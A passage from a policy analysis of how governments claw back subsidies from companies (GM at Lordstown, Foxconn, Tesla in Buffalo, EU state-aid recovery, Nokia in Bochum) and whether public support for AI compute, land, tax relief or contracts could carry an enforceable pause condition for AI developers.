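Some of these changes were fair exchanges. Lockheed Martin cut its target from 800 jobs to 550, a reduction of 31%, and gave up 27% of its grant. Others made the same promise easier to keep. Comerica, a bank that had promised 200 jobs when it moved its headquarters to Dallas, was allowed to count 15 relocated senior executives toward that total, including its chief executive. One company had its target lowered the day before its deadline.

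Companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24% more likely to oppose the request for records, while those that had already paid a clawback were 12 to 15% less likely. Jensen and Thrall suggest a company with a public penalty has little left to hide. The sample is small and companies may have had other reasons to object, but the pattern makes sense. It also means a count of clawbacks can make the companies that paid look worse than those that quietly renegotiated.

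Texas was not the only state to do this. A 2016 audit of New York's Excelsior Jobs Program found that officials had lowered job targets to match what companies had achieved, and Governing reports that the public often does not learn of such broken promises. The Commerce Department did the same on a larger scale when it amended CHIPS awards to move deadlines before companies had missed them. A government that wanted to know whether an AI pause condition worked would have to publish every amendment as well as every breach.

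### Whether clawbacks change what companies do

A state can enforce every clause of its incentive contracts and still get very little for its money. In *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation*, Jensen (2017) compared companies that received the main incentives in Maryland and Virginia with similar companies that did not, and found that the incentives had essentially no effect on jobs. He chose and published his methods before receiving the data, so he could not adjust them to produce a particular result.

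He then removed the companies that had faced clawbacks for breaking their agreements. The remaining companies still did no better than their unsubsidised counterparts, so cheating by some recipients does not fully explain why the programmes failed. Many of the companies that kept their promises would probably have hired the workers anyway.

California audits recipients of its hiring credit against specific targets, and the credit seems to have a better record. Companies that won it expanded locally, with little sign that they cut jobs in other states. The difference may come from how California chooses recipients rather than from the threat of losing the credit.

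The same problem could arise with a pause condition. An AI developer that never expects to build a model dangerous enough to trigger the condition would accept the support and comply for years, and the government would have spent money without preventing anything.

Another study tested whether a clawback motivates people better than a payment made afterwards. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank gave some car dealers their bonuses in advance, subject to a clawback, while others earned bonuses of the same value after the sales. The dealers facing clawbacks sold 5% fewer vehicles, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Clawback contracts are costly* (2020). The foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, concludes that states should pay for success instead. The result is weak evidence about large companies, because selling cars is unlike a one-time decision about whether to close a factory,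 but it casts doubt on the common assumption that people always work harder to keep money than to earn it.

Monitoring may matter more than the form of the payment. *Tax Subsidy Information and Local Economic Effects* (De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2024) found that subsidies were associated with more jobs where the law required officials to report on them to others in government. Laws requiring public disclosure had little effect, because governments switched to other kinds of incentive or published outdated figures. De Simone said in *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching* (McCombs School of Business) that officials may fear a backlash when a subsidy disappoints.

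The prospect of future subsidies also gives companies a reason to keep their promises, apart from any contract. Dong and his co-authors found that a company that met its target in one state was more likely to win later subsidies, both there and elsewhere. This incentive works for a manufacturer that expects to build many plants, but a developer close to finishing an extremely valuable model might care much less about its next grant.

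### General Motors at Lordstown

General Motors agreed not to close a factory, a promise that resembles a duty to refrain. According to Bricker Graydon's *Ohio Attorney General pushes for GM to repay $60M in tax incentives*, the company agreed to keep its Lordstown car plant running through 2028 and to retain 3,700 jobs until 2040 in return for two Ohio tax credits. It collected $60.3 million between 2009 and 2016, then stopped production in March 2019, blaming weak demand for small cars.

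The agreements let Ohio demand all of the money back. In March 2020 the state's development agency told GM that it would recommend a full refund, according to ProPublica's June 2020 article *GM Closed the Lordstown Auto Plant*. GM asked the state to forgive all or most of the debt, and pointed out that it was building a $2.3 billion battery plant nearby with the Korean company LG Chem.

State leaders then disagreed in public. Governor Mike DeWine said Ohio was "not actively pursuing" the full amount, according to a headline listed in The Business Journal's *Tax Authority Says GM Owes $28M for Violating Lordstown Agreement*. Six days later, Attorney General Dave Yost demanded all of it. Yost is elected separately from the governor, so he was free to treat the money as an unpaid debt even though DeWine, who was responsible for the region's jobs, had reason to keep GM happy.

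Yost argued that full repayment would cost GM only 1% of what it saved in 2019 by closing the plant. That implies savings of about $6 billion, which is hard to believe for one factory and probably includes GM's wider restructuring. Even if GM saved only a tenth of that, its savings that year would have been ten times the repayment. A clawback of that size could compensate the state but could hardly have kept the plant open.

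In September 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority ordered GM to repay $28 million, or 46% of the credits, and to spend another $12 million in the region by the end of 2022. The authority had considered "the effect of market conditions", according to The Vindicator's *Ohio orders GM to refund $28M tax cut* (2020). At the same meeting it awarded the battery plant a new tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million. ProPublica's *Ohio Just Ordered GM to Repay $28 Million in Tax Breaks* reported that Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First called the $28 million the biggest clawback his group could point to, but still thought Ohio should have sought the full amount.

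Some of the $12 million also helped GM. The village of Lordstown received $3 million for a water tower to support development there, most notably the battery plant. Youngstown State University and its partners received $5 million to train workers, partly for that plant, according to The Business Journal's *‘Voltage Valley’ Receives $12M Jolt from GM Tax Clawbacks*.

Ohio's support for the replacement plant has had mixed results. Battery production stopped in January 2026 because of weak demand, according to The Business Journal's *Ultium anticipates bringing back workers in August*. About 850 workers were to return in stages from 27 July, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Ultium recharges Lordstown workforce* (2026).

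Accepting market conditions as an excuse, as Ohio did, would be dangerous in a pause condition. Demand for small cars really had collapsed in Ohio's case, but a developer facing a pause could almost always point to a rival about to release a better model. If market conditions reduced the penalty, it would be smallest in a close race, which is the situation the condition was written for.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

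Wisconsin avoided most of this argument because it had not yet paid. In 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, promised to invest about $10 billion in a factory for large display screens and employ up to 13,000 people. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, which Foxconn could collect only after hiring workers and spending money.

Foxconn soon reduced its plans. It needed at least 260 eligible employees at the end of 2018 to receive anything for that year, and it reported 178. It needed 520 at the end of 2019 and claimed to have them, but the state's development agency counted only 281. The agency also objected that Foxconn was not building the factory described in the contract, and refused to pay for either year.

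In April 2021 Foxconn and the state replaced their contract. The new one offered Foxconn up to $80 million for creating 1,454 jobs and investing $672 million, which reduced the offer per promised job from about $219,000 to about $55,000. Foxconn then began to qualify, and received about $29 million for its 2020 results. In late 2025 it announced a further investment of about $569 million in the area, and the state modestly increased the available credits.

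Wisconsin also renegotiated, but it had a stronger position than Ohio, where GM already had the money and could wait. Foxconn could collect nothing under the old contract unless it built the original factory, so it had to propose a smaller project for a smaller subsidy.

Payment on performance protected the state's tax credits, but not the hundreds of millions of dollars that local governments spent on land, roads and water pipes before Foxconn hired anyone. The local governments had some protection, because Foxconn had guaranteed to pay property taxes from 2023 as if its site were worth $1.4 billion. Microsoft has since bought much of the land for data centres.

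A government could pay for a pause in a similar way, by releasing support for each month in which inspectors confirmed that the developer had stopped. It would then never have much to recover, but it would have to offer something other than computing power for training.

### Tesla in Buffalo

New York spent about $959 million up front on a solar-panel factory in Buffalo and its equipment, and let SolarCity, which Tesla bought in 2016, rent it for $1 a year. The company promised to spend $5 billion in the state over ten years and to employ 1,460 people in Buffalo. It would owe $41.2 million for each year it missed its targets.

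A fixed penalty avoids arguments over how much of the subsidy to recover, but $41.2 million was only about 4% of what the state had spent. Tesla could have missed its targets for ten years and paid less than half of the factory's cost.

The first important test was due in April 2020. Tesla said shortly before the deadline that it had enough workers, but then the pandemic closed the factory. New York extended the deadline by a year, and later to the end of 2021. Tesla then reported that it had met the target, so the state collected no penalty for that test.

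The delay was reasonable in a pandemic, but the work also changed. Solar roofs sold much more slowly than Tesla had hoped, and many of the Buffalo employees who counted towards the target were labelling images for its driver-assistance software. Tesla met the jobs target, but New York did not get the solar industry it had paid for.

| | General Motors, Ohio | Foxconn, Wisconsin | Tesla, New York |
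|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Keep a car plant open and retain 3,700 jobs | Up to 13,000 jobs and about $10 billion invested | 1,460 jobs in Buffalo and $5 billion spent in the state |
| When the state paid | Over several years, before the promise ended | After performance | Before performance |
| What the contract allowed | Recovery of all $60.3 million | Refusal of any credit below yearly minimums | $41.2 million for each missed year |
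| Outcome | $28 million repayment ordered, plus $12 million of local spending | No credits for 2018 or 2019, then a smaller contract | Deadline moved twice, no penalty at the first test |

### Recovery orders in the European Union

In all three American cases, the government that had given the subsidy decided whether to enforce the condition. The European Union takes part of that decision away from its member states. Its treaties generally forbid them to give companies aid that distorts competition unless the European Commission approves it. A government must notify the Commission of most planned aid and wait for an answer before paying.

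If a government pays aid without the Commission's approval and the Commission finds the aid incompatible with EU rules, it must order the government to recover the money. The only exception is where recovery would violate a general principle of EU law, such as the protection of a company's legitimate expectation that it could keep the aid. The Commission can use the same procedure if a company misuses approved aid by breaking its conditions.

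Under the European rule, the company owes compound interest from the day it received the aid. If it had €100 million for eight years at 4%, it would repay about €137 million. A CHIPS recipient owes interest only from the final notice, so the European rule removes far more of the benefit of holding the money.

The Commission has ten years to act from the day the company received the aid, and any formal step it takes restarts that period. After a recovery order, the government usually has four months to collect. It uses its own courts and procedures, but they must allow immediate and effective recovery. Practically the only defence the EU's Court of Justice accepts from a government is that recovery is absolutely impossible, and the company's financial trouble is not enough to show that. If the company cannot pay, the government must register its claim in the insolvency proceedings and, if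 necessary, let the company close.

Ireland's dispute over Apple is the best-known example of a government that did not want to recover aid. In 2016 the Commission decided that Irish tax rulings had given Apple up to €13 billion in unlawful aid, and ordered Ireland to recover it. Ireland had built much of its economy on attracting companies like Apple, and it joined Apple in challenging the order. In the meantime it had to collect about €14.3 billion, including interest, and hold it in a blocked account. A lower court sided with Apple and Ireland in 2020, but the Court of Justice upheld the order in September 2024. Ireland has since moved the money to its treasury.

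Governments that delay recovering aid can face fines. In 1999 the Commission ordered Italy to recover aid to companies in Venice and Chioggia. In 2015 the Court of Justice ordered Italy to pay €30 million because it had still not finished, plus €12 million for every further six months of delay.

Recovery improved once the Commission began to press member states harder. At the end of 2004, they had recovered only about a quarter of the unlawful aid the Commission had ordered them to recover since 2000. By 2010, according to the Commission's figures, the share was well over four-fifths. These figures cover only aid the Commission had identified, not unlawful aid it missed. Still, American states have no comparable record of collecting what companies owe.

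#### Regional aid and Nokia's closure in Bochum

The EU's general exemption for regional aid also requires a company to keep a subsidised investment in the area for at least five years after completing it, or three years if the company is small or medium-sized. The company may replace outdated machines as long as the business stays in the area. Since 2017, a company has had to confirm that it did not move the same activity from elsewhere in Europe in the two years before it applied, and to promise not to do so for two years after completing the investment.

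A fixed period lets a company leave without penalty once it ends. Nokia used almost €60 million of aid from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia to expand its phone factory in Bochum during the 1990s. In return, it had to keep 2,860 jobs there until September 2006. In January 2008, sixteen months after that duty ended, Nokia announced that it would close the factory, which employed about 2,300 people, and make phones in Romania.

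The state could not claim money for the closure itself, so it argued that Nokia had employed too few people in earlier years and demanded about €41 million, or roughly €60 million with interest. Nokia disputed this, but the two sides settled later that year, and Nokia paid €20 million towards new jobs and businesses in Bochum.

The government had apparently not pressed this claim while the factory was open. It had little reason to, because a fine might have encouraged Nokia to leave. Once Nokia had decided to go, it had much less to lose, and voters were furious. A government might similarly ignore small breaches of a pause condition by a developer it valued, and act on them only after the relationship had failed.

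### March-in rights over federally funded inventions

The United States has another forfeiture power that it has rarely tried to use. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can generally keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, but the funding agency may "march in" and make the owner license the invention to others if, for example, the owner fails to develop it or cannot meet a health need. Patients' groups have repeatedly asked the National Institutes of Health to do this for expensive drugs. It has always refused, most recently in 2023 over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi. The Biden administration proposed that agencies consider price in such decisions but did not finalise the proposal. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard that he was beginning the march-in process over its patents, during a much wider dispute between the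 university and the Trump administration. No agency is publicly known to have imposed a compulsory licence under the Act, on Harvard or anyone else. Still, after agencies had declined for 45 years to use the power in disputes over medicines, the government threatened to use it in a dispute that was mainly about something else. An AI developer might fear that a broadly written pause condition would be used in the same way.

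### Who decides, and what they lose by insisting

These systems differ most in how much the person who decides on recovery would suffer from it.

| System | Who decides | What they lose by insisting |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS clawbacks | The Commerce Secretary | Progress on American factories, and perhaps value in the government's shares |
| Ohio tax credits | The state's tax credit authority | Goodwill from a large employer, and possibly its next plant |
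| Wisconsin's Foxconn credits | The state's development agency | Little money, but it must admit that a famous project has failed |
| New York's Buffalo factory | The state's development agency | The tenant of a factory the state paid for |
| North Rhine-Westphalia's grants | The state government | The factory, unless the company is already leaving |
| EU state aid | The European Commission | Political goodwill, but no factory or jobs of its own |
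| March-in rights | The agency that funded the research | Cooperation from universities and companies it relies on |

The European Commission has the strongest record of collecting money, probably partly because it has the least to lose from any one recovery. It can also rely on clearer law, compound interest and a court that can fine governments. Wisconsin did nearly as well without an outside enforcer because it only had to refuse a payment. When a government has already paid and still needs something from the company, it tends to settle for less than the full amount, as Ohio did.

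Politics can still influence rules that an independent body enforces. The Commission relaxed its rules on approving aid during the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Governments therefore had less need to break the rules. If an independent body enforced a pause condition, developers would have good reason to lobby for a weaker trigger instead.

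An independent enforcer can also be slow. Eight years passed between the Commission's order against Apple and the final judgment. The delay did the public little financial harm because the money was held in a blocked account during the litigation. A model that a developer has already trained and released can't be held in the same way while a case is decided.

The Commission can act faster by ordering a government to suspend unlawful aid during an investigation. It can also order provisional recovery, but only if the case is urgent, the payment is clearly aid and a competitor faces serious and irreparable damage. The power to suspend would be more useful for a pause condition, because an independent body could cut off a developer's subsidised computing power on the day the trigger occurred and leave repayment to a later hearing.

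## Public money and compute that could carry a pause condition

A government can respond to a trigger by cutting off a developer's support only if the developer is receiving some at the time. As of late 2026, most public support for AI in the United States goes to chipmakers, data-centre builders and university researchers. The leading developers receive little in grants or free computing power. They benefit more from tax rules, a tariff exemption and faster permits, which are awkward to attach a pause condition to.

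### Tax relief and a tariff exemption

The largest CHIPS subsidy still open to new projects is the section 48D tax credit, which now pays 35% of a company's qualifying investment, according to the U.S. Code's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls it a data-centre subsidy and urges Congress to let it expire on schedule. If the credit did subsidise data centres in the ordinary sense of the term, it would be an obvious place for a pause condition, because it already has a recapture rule.

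But a data centre cannot claim the credit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advanced manufacturing facility of an eligible taxpayer*, a facility qualifies only if its primary purpose is to make semiconductors or the equipment for making them. It passes this test if these products account for more than half of its potential output. A plant that makes only polysilicon for chip factories fails, and a data centre, which only uses finished chips, is even further from qualifying. OpenAI appears to have read the rules the same way, because in October 2025 it asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

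Michel's label is fair in an indirect sense. A chipmaker that spends $10 billion on a qualifying factory gets $3.5 billion back, and it may pass some of that on through lower prices to the data centres that buy its chips. It has little reason to do so while demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

Who claims the credit matters more for a pause condition. The tax authority could recapture it only from the chipmaker, which has no control over a customer's training run once it has delivered the chips. The credit is also about to close to new projects, since only those that begin construction by the end of 2026 can claim it, as Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* explains. If Congress granted the extension OpenAI asked for, developers would have a credit of their own to lose, and that would be the time to add the condition.

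Data-centre owners benefit from a general tax rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. In *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls on Congress to repeal this rule for data centres. The benefit is mostly one of timing. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $2.1 billion either way, but the rule gives it the whole sum at once instead of in five yearly portions of $420 million. If the first portion would have been paid immediately and the interest rate is 8%, getting the money early is worth about $290 million.

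Campaigners quote much larger numbers. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) calculates that three companies avoided $50 billion in federal tax in 2025. That total is a poor guide to how much money a pause condition could put at risk, because tax bills can fall for many reasons and some of the tax is only deferred.

A tariff exemption may be worth more than the faster tax deduction. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% duty on advanced computing chips but exempted those for use in American data centres, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). On $10 billion of imported chips, the exemption saves up to $2.5 billion, more than eight times the benefit of the deduction. The administration has also considered wider tariffs. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that tariffs on both chips and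 servers for data centres would cost the United States about $180 billion a year. CCIA represents companies that would pay those tariffs. The existing exemption is worth less than its estimate because the present tariff is much narrower.

The president could withdraw this exemption by proclamation, without having to recover any money. But a trade law about imports that threaten national security probably would not let him tax one company for how it trains its models. The threat of withdrawal would also be weakest against a developer that already had its chips.

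### CHIPS research money

Commerce has moved some of its CHIPS research budget towards AI since it cancelled Natcast's award. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) signed a $500 million agreement with SandboxAQ, a company that uses AI to search for new materials. SandboxAQ is to look for catalysts, magnets without rare earths, batteries for chip factories, and substitutes for "forever chemicals". The government gets a share of future royalties and a minority stake, which Quantum Computing Report's *SandboxAQ Secures $500 Million CHIPS Act R&D Award* describes as non-voting.

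SandboxAQ had raised a little under $1 billion from private investors by 2025, so the award is large for the company and the threat of losing it would be serious. But SandboxAQ develops specialised models for chemistry and physics, so a pause condition aimed at the most capable general models would probably never apply to it.

In July, Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies for a total of $874 million. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, reports that GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million for optical data links, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that connects several chips. Cytera approves of the change in policy but calls the sum modest for the industry. None of the recipients he names is a leading AI developer, but the letters give Commerce a good opportunity to add conditions because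 it has not yet committed the money.

### Federal land, power and permits

The scarcest thing a government can offer a developer is probably electricity, or permission to generate it. *Special Compute Zones*, an early 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains why by comparing the cost of a data centre with the cost of its electricity. A data centre built around Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity cost about 5% as much, or roughly $560 a year per chip. A chip that sits idle for six months waiting for power therefore loses about $5,600 of its value, enough to pay for ten years of its electricity.

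Developers have asked for this help. Anthropic proposed faster permits for data centres, the option to build on federal land, and quicker connections to the grid.

The Energy Department selected four of its sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. Amentum would build a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of generation beside it, but NNSA (2026) stressed that the choice was not a final award.

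Nine days later the department announced a partnership at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, which it expects to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The data center campus there will cost $100 billion, according to Tamborrino (*$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, the department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited, according to Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). Bazilian and Owens (*The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, 2026) point out that a federal site removes one bottleneck, but developers must still deal with environmental review, power supply, financing and construction.

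The $100 billion is what the campus will cost to build, so the public support is much smaller. The figure still indicates how much a tenant could lose if the government ended its lease. However, the tenant may be a company like Amentum, which would rent the computing power to others. A pause condition in Amentum's lease would bind the AI developer only if Amentum had to include the same condition in its customer contracts.

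### Defence contracts and shared research computers

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. These are payments for work, so they are not subsidies, but the government can generally end such contracts when it no longer wants them.

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department had a serious argument, because a private supplier would otherwise decide which lawful military operations its product could support. But the episode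 is a warning against relying on defence contracts to enforce a pause, because the government used its position as a customer to try to remove a developer's limits. A military that wanted the newest model would also be reluctant to enforce a pause.

The dispute also tested how much a developer depends on such work. Anthropic's annual revenue was then about $14 billion, so even the whole $200 million would have been less than 1.5% of that. The supply-chain label was potentially more damaging because it could deter other customers.

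The Energy Department's partnerships are looser. The department signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The companies mostly supply models and expertise to government laboratories. Losing access to a laboratory's scientists and data would inconvenience a developer but would hardly stop it from training models.

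The National AI Research Resource hands out computing power, but the government cannot discipline the leading AI developers by threatening to close it, because they are donors to the programme. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. Its users are university researchers and teachers. Nvidia contributed about $30 million worth of support and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits, and OpenAI and Anthropic donated access to their models.

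### State exemptions

More than 30 states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up about $928 million in revenue this way in fiscal year 2023. To qualify, a company must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs, and it must sign an agreement with the state's development agency. A state could add a pause clause to the next such agreement.

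Michel (2026) argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* that a sales-tax exemption makes the tax system more neutral if it is available to businesses generally. Many economists would agree that sales taxes should fall on consumers, not on business equipment. An exemption with a $150 million minimum that only data centres can claim is harder to defend on that ground. Whether an exemption counts as a subsidy hardly matters for a pause condition, since a company would lose the same money either way.

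Competition between states matters more. If Virginia required developers to pause and Ohio did not, a developer could put its next data centre in Ohio. The exemption would also usually go to whoever owns the servers, which may be a cloud company rather than the developer. Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, describes the attention to Meta's credits as part of Congress's response to voters' anger about data centres. That anger may now make states bolder, but it is largely about electricity bills, land and water, so a state that responded to it would be more likely to cancel the exemption than to bargain over model safety.

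### Public compute in Europe and India

Foreign governments give computing power directly to companies more often than the United States does. The European Union has a network of "AI factories", public supercomputers with support staff for researchers and young companies. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each, to be built with private investors. Mistral, the leading French developer, used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, while building its first model in 2023. It has since raised billions of euros privately. If a pause condition on that early computing time had ended with the support, it would have expired before Mistral built anything much more capable than its small first model.

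The United Kingdom spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and plans to expand its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. The main users are researchers.

India's arrangement comes closest to what a pause condition would need. In 2024 its government approved about ₹10,400 crore ($1.25 billion) for AI, and it subsidizes chip rental for selected companies. It promised Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100 chips for six months to train a model for Indian languages. An official could suspend that allocation partway through a training run, and Sarvam would struggle to replace it. But such models are well behind the most capable ones, so the state would have the most leverage over a developer that posed comparatively little danger.

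| Support | Approximate size | Who receives it | Existing conditions | How a government could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 48D credit | 35% of qualifying investment | Makers of chips and chip-making equipment | No prohibited expansion in China for ten years | Recapture |
| First-year tax deduction | About $290 million per $10 billion of servers in the example | Companies that buy equipment | Business use | New law |
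| Chip tariff exemption | Up to 25% of the import price | Importers of chips | Use in a US data centre | New proclamation |
| CHIPS research awards | $500 million, plus $874 million proposed | Materials and chip companies | Shares and royalties from SandboxAQ | Withhold payments or terminate |
| Federal sites | Land and speed, at up to $100 billion campuses | Data-centre builders | Permits and safety reviews | Refuse or end the lease |
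| Defence contracts | Up to $200 million per developer | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 | Terms of each contract | End the contract |
| National AI Research Resource | Tens of millions of dollars in company donations, plus public machines | University researchers | Approved research | End the allocation |
| State exemptions | $928 million in Virginia in one year | Data-centre owners and tenants | Investment and jobs | Refuse new agreements or repeal |
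| EU, UK and Indian compute | €20 billion, £225 million and $1.25 billion programmes | Researchers and smaller developers | Approved projects | End the allocation |

### The safety terms that lasted 190 days

The United States has once ordered agencies to attach safety terms to support for AI developers. President Biden signed the executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each and lease them to companies that would build data centres for training the most advanced models.

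The leases were to contain several unusual terms, as far as the law allowed. Companies had to follow government standards for physical and computer security, which expressly covered model weights. Companies that owned or operated the data centres had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST. The institute would help evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site for national security and other significant risks. Companies also had to report their investors, and the government could exclude any it considered a security risk. Applicants for a site had to describe the training they planned to do there.

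These terms would have given the government advance notice of large training runs and an outside evaluation of the results, both of which a pause condition needs. But the order did not specify what would happen if an evaluation went badly, so a developer could have let the institute test a model, learned that it was dangerous and continued training without breaching the order's terms.

The terms also covered only the site and the work done there. A developer could have trained a riskier model in a private data centre in Texas without breaching its lease in Idaho. The China guardrails do not have this gap because they cover what a recipient does elsewhere with its own money.

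Under the order, companies had to pay fair market rent, the costs of environmental reviews and the full cost of their own clean electricity. Their main reward for accepting the safety terms was a suitable site and faster permits, so a government can evidently ask for such terms without paying a large subsidy. It is unknown whether developers would have accepted, because no company had to decide.

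President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days. By then the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites, but apparently no one had signed a lease that would preserve the order's terms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the order's diversity and climate requirements. The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), dropped the security and evaluation terms as well.

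Trump's order is more generous. It directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support for large data centres. That support could include grants, loans, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power.

One clause in the order could discourage agencies from adding a pause condition. Federal funding can trigger a long environmental review, but the order exempts financial support if the agency lacks substantial control over how a company uses it. The order presumes the agency lacks that control when the government pays less than half of a project's cost. An agency that reserved the right to stop a developer's training would have more control, and opponents of a data centre could cite that right in court to argue that the project needed a review. The presumption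 might well survive such a challenge, but the risk would give a cautious official a reason to leave the condition out.

### Faster permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress had proposed a more demanding bargain than Biden's. It wanted the government to create "Special Compute Zones", each able to support at least five gigawatts of AI computing, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, developers would commit to security strong enough to resist hackers working for a foreign state.

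IFP saw weak security as a collective action problem, like the one that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause. If quick access to power were reserved for secure developers, developers could move faster by improving their security. A former National Security Council official made a similar complaint about weak market incentives in ChinaTalk's *How to Build Compute in America*.

This remedy would work less well for a pause, because a developer that pauses may not be able to use all five gigawatts, as it still could while improving its security. The bargain would be more attractive if the condition stopped only the dangerous training run and let the developer use the site to serve customers with older models.

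IFP criticised Biden's order for slow permitting, for insisting on clean energy and for security terms that were too weak, and asked the new administration to fix all three. Trump's July order dealt with permitting and clean energy but removed the security terms, so developers got much of the benefit without the commitment IFP had wanted in exchange. The government now has less to trade, since companies will not accept conditions in return for something they already receive.

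Other groups want to use the same leverage for different ends. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* would require renewable energy and ban power from oil, gas and nuclear plants. Each extra demand makes a federal site less attractive, and a developer with enough money can avoid them all by building on private land. Supporters of a pause condition would compete with supporters of clean energy and local jobs for limited bargaining power.

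### Which developers depend on public support

Private spending on AI is far larger than the public support. More than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centres in the United States, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). SandboxAQ's award and the seven proposed ones total $1.374 billion, less than 0.3% of that. Microsoft expected to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, as IFP noted, and OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion over four years. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one private round in February 2026, and the largest defence contract it could have lost that month was worth less than 1% of that amount.

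Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can also pay for much of their computing from the profits of other businesses. None of the large American developers needs a grant to train its next model. They benefit from the tariff exemption, tax deductions and quick permits, and a developer short of electricity might care a great deal about a federal site. But most of these benefits come from rules that apply to a whole industry. If a government withdrew them from one developer for refusing to pause, it would be regulating that developer through the customs or permit office, and a law requiring the pause would be clearer.

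The companies that depend on public support are smaller: Sarvam in India, young European companies that use the AI factories, and perhaps SandboxAQ. University researchers depend on it most. A pause condition limited to public money would therefore tend to bind those least able to build a dangerous model. It could still be useful as a precedent, or as insurance in case a public programme grew large enough to support a leading developer.

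### What US law would allow

An American agency needs authority from Congress to attach a condition to public support, and that authority differs by type of support. A pause condition on a tax credit would require an amendment to the tax code. For a grant, an agency could rely on a general power to set contract terms, as Commerce did when it extended the Technology Clawback to a recipient's related companies.

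Leases of military land are a promising case. The statute that Trump's order cites for them lets the department set terms it believes will promote national defence or serve the public interest. Leases must also let the government revoke them at any time, unless the department decides that omitting this power would be better for the country. The statute's wording would fairly easily allow a pause condition. But investors in a $100 billion campus would probably insist that the department give up its power to revoke the lease, or at least define exactly when it could use it.

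#### Conditions that reach beyond the funded work

A useful pause condition would cover training that a developer pays for itself, which raises a constitutional question. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that offered grants to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad but required recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some recipients feared that this would alienate the people they were trying to help and restrict what they could say in privately funded work.

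The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts explained that Congress may define what its money pays for but may not use it to control a recipient's speech outside the programme. He admitted that the line between the two is not always clear.

The decision protects freedom of speech, but it does not give companies a general right to be free of conditions on their other business. The Expansion Clawback already restricts what a chipmaker does in China with its own money. A pause condition that covers private training runs is therefore reasonably likely to survive a legal challenge if training a model counts as conduct, like building a factory.

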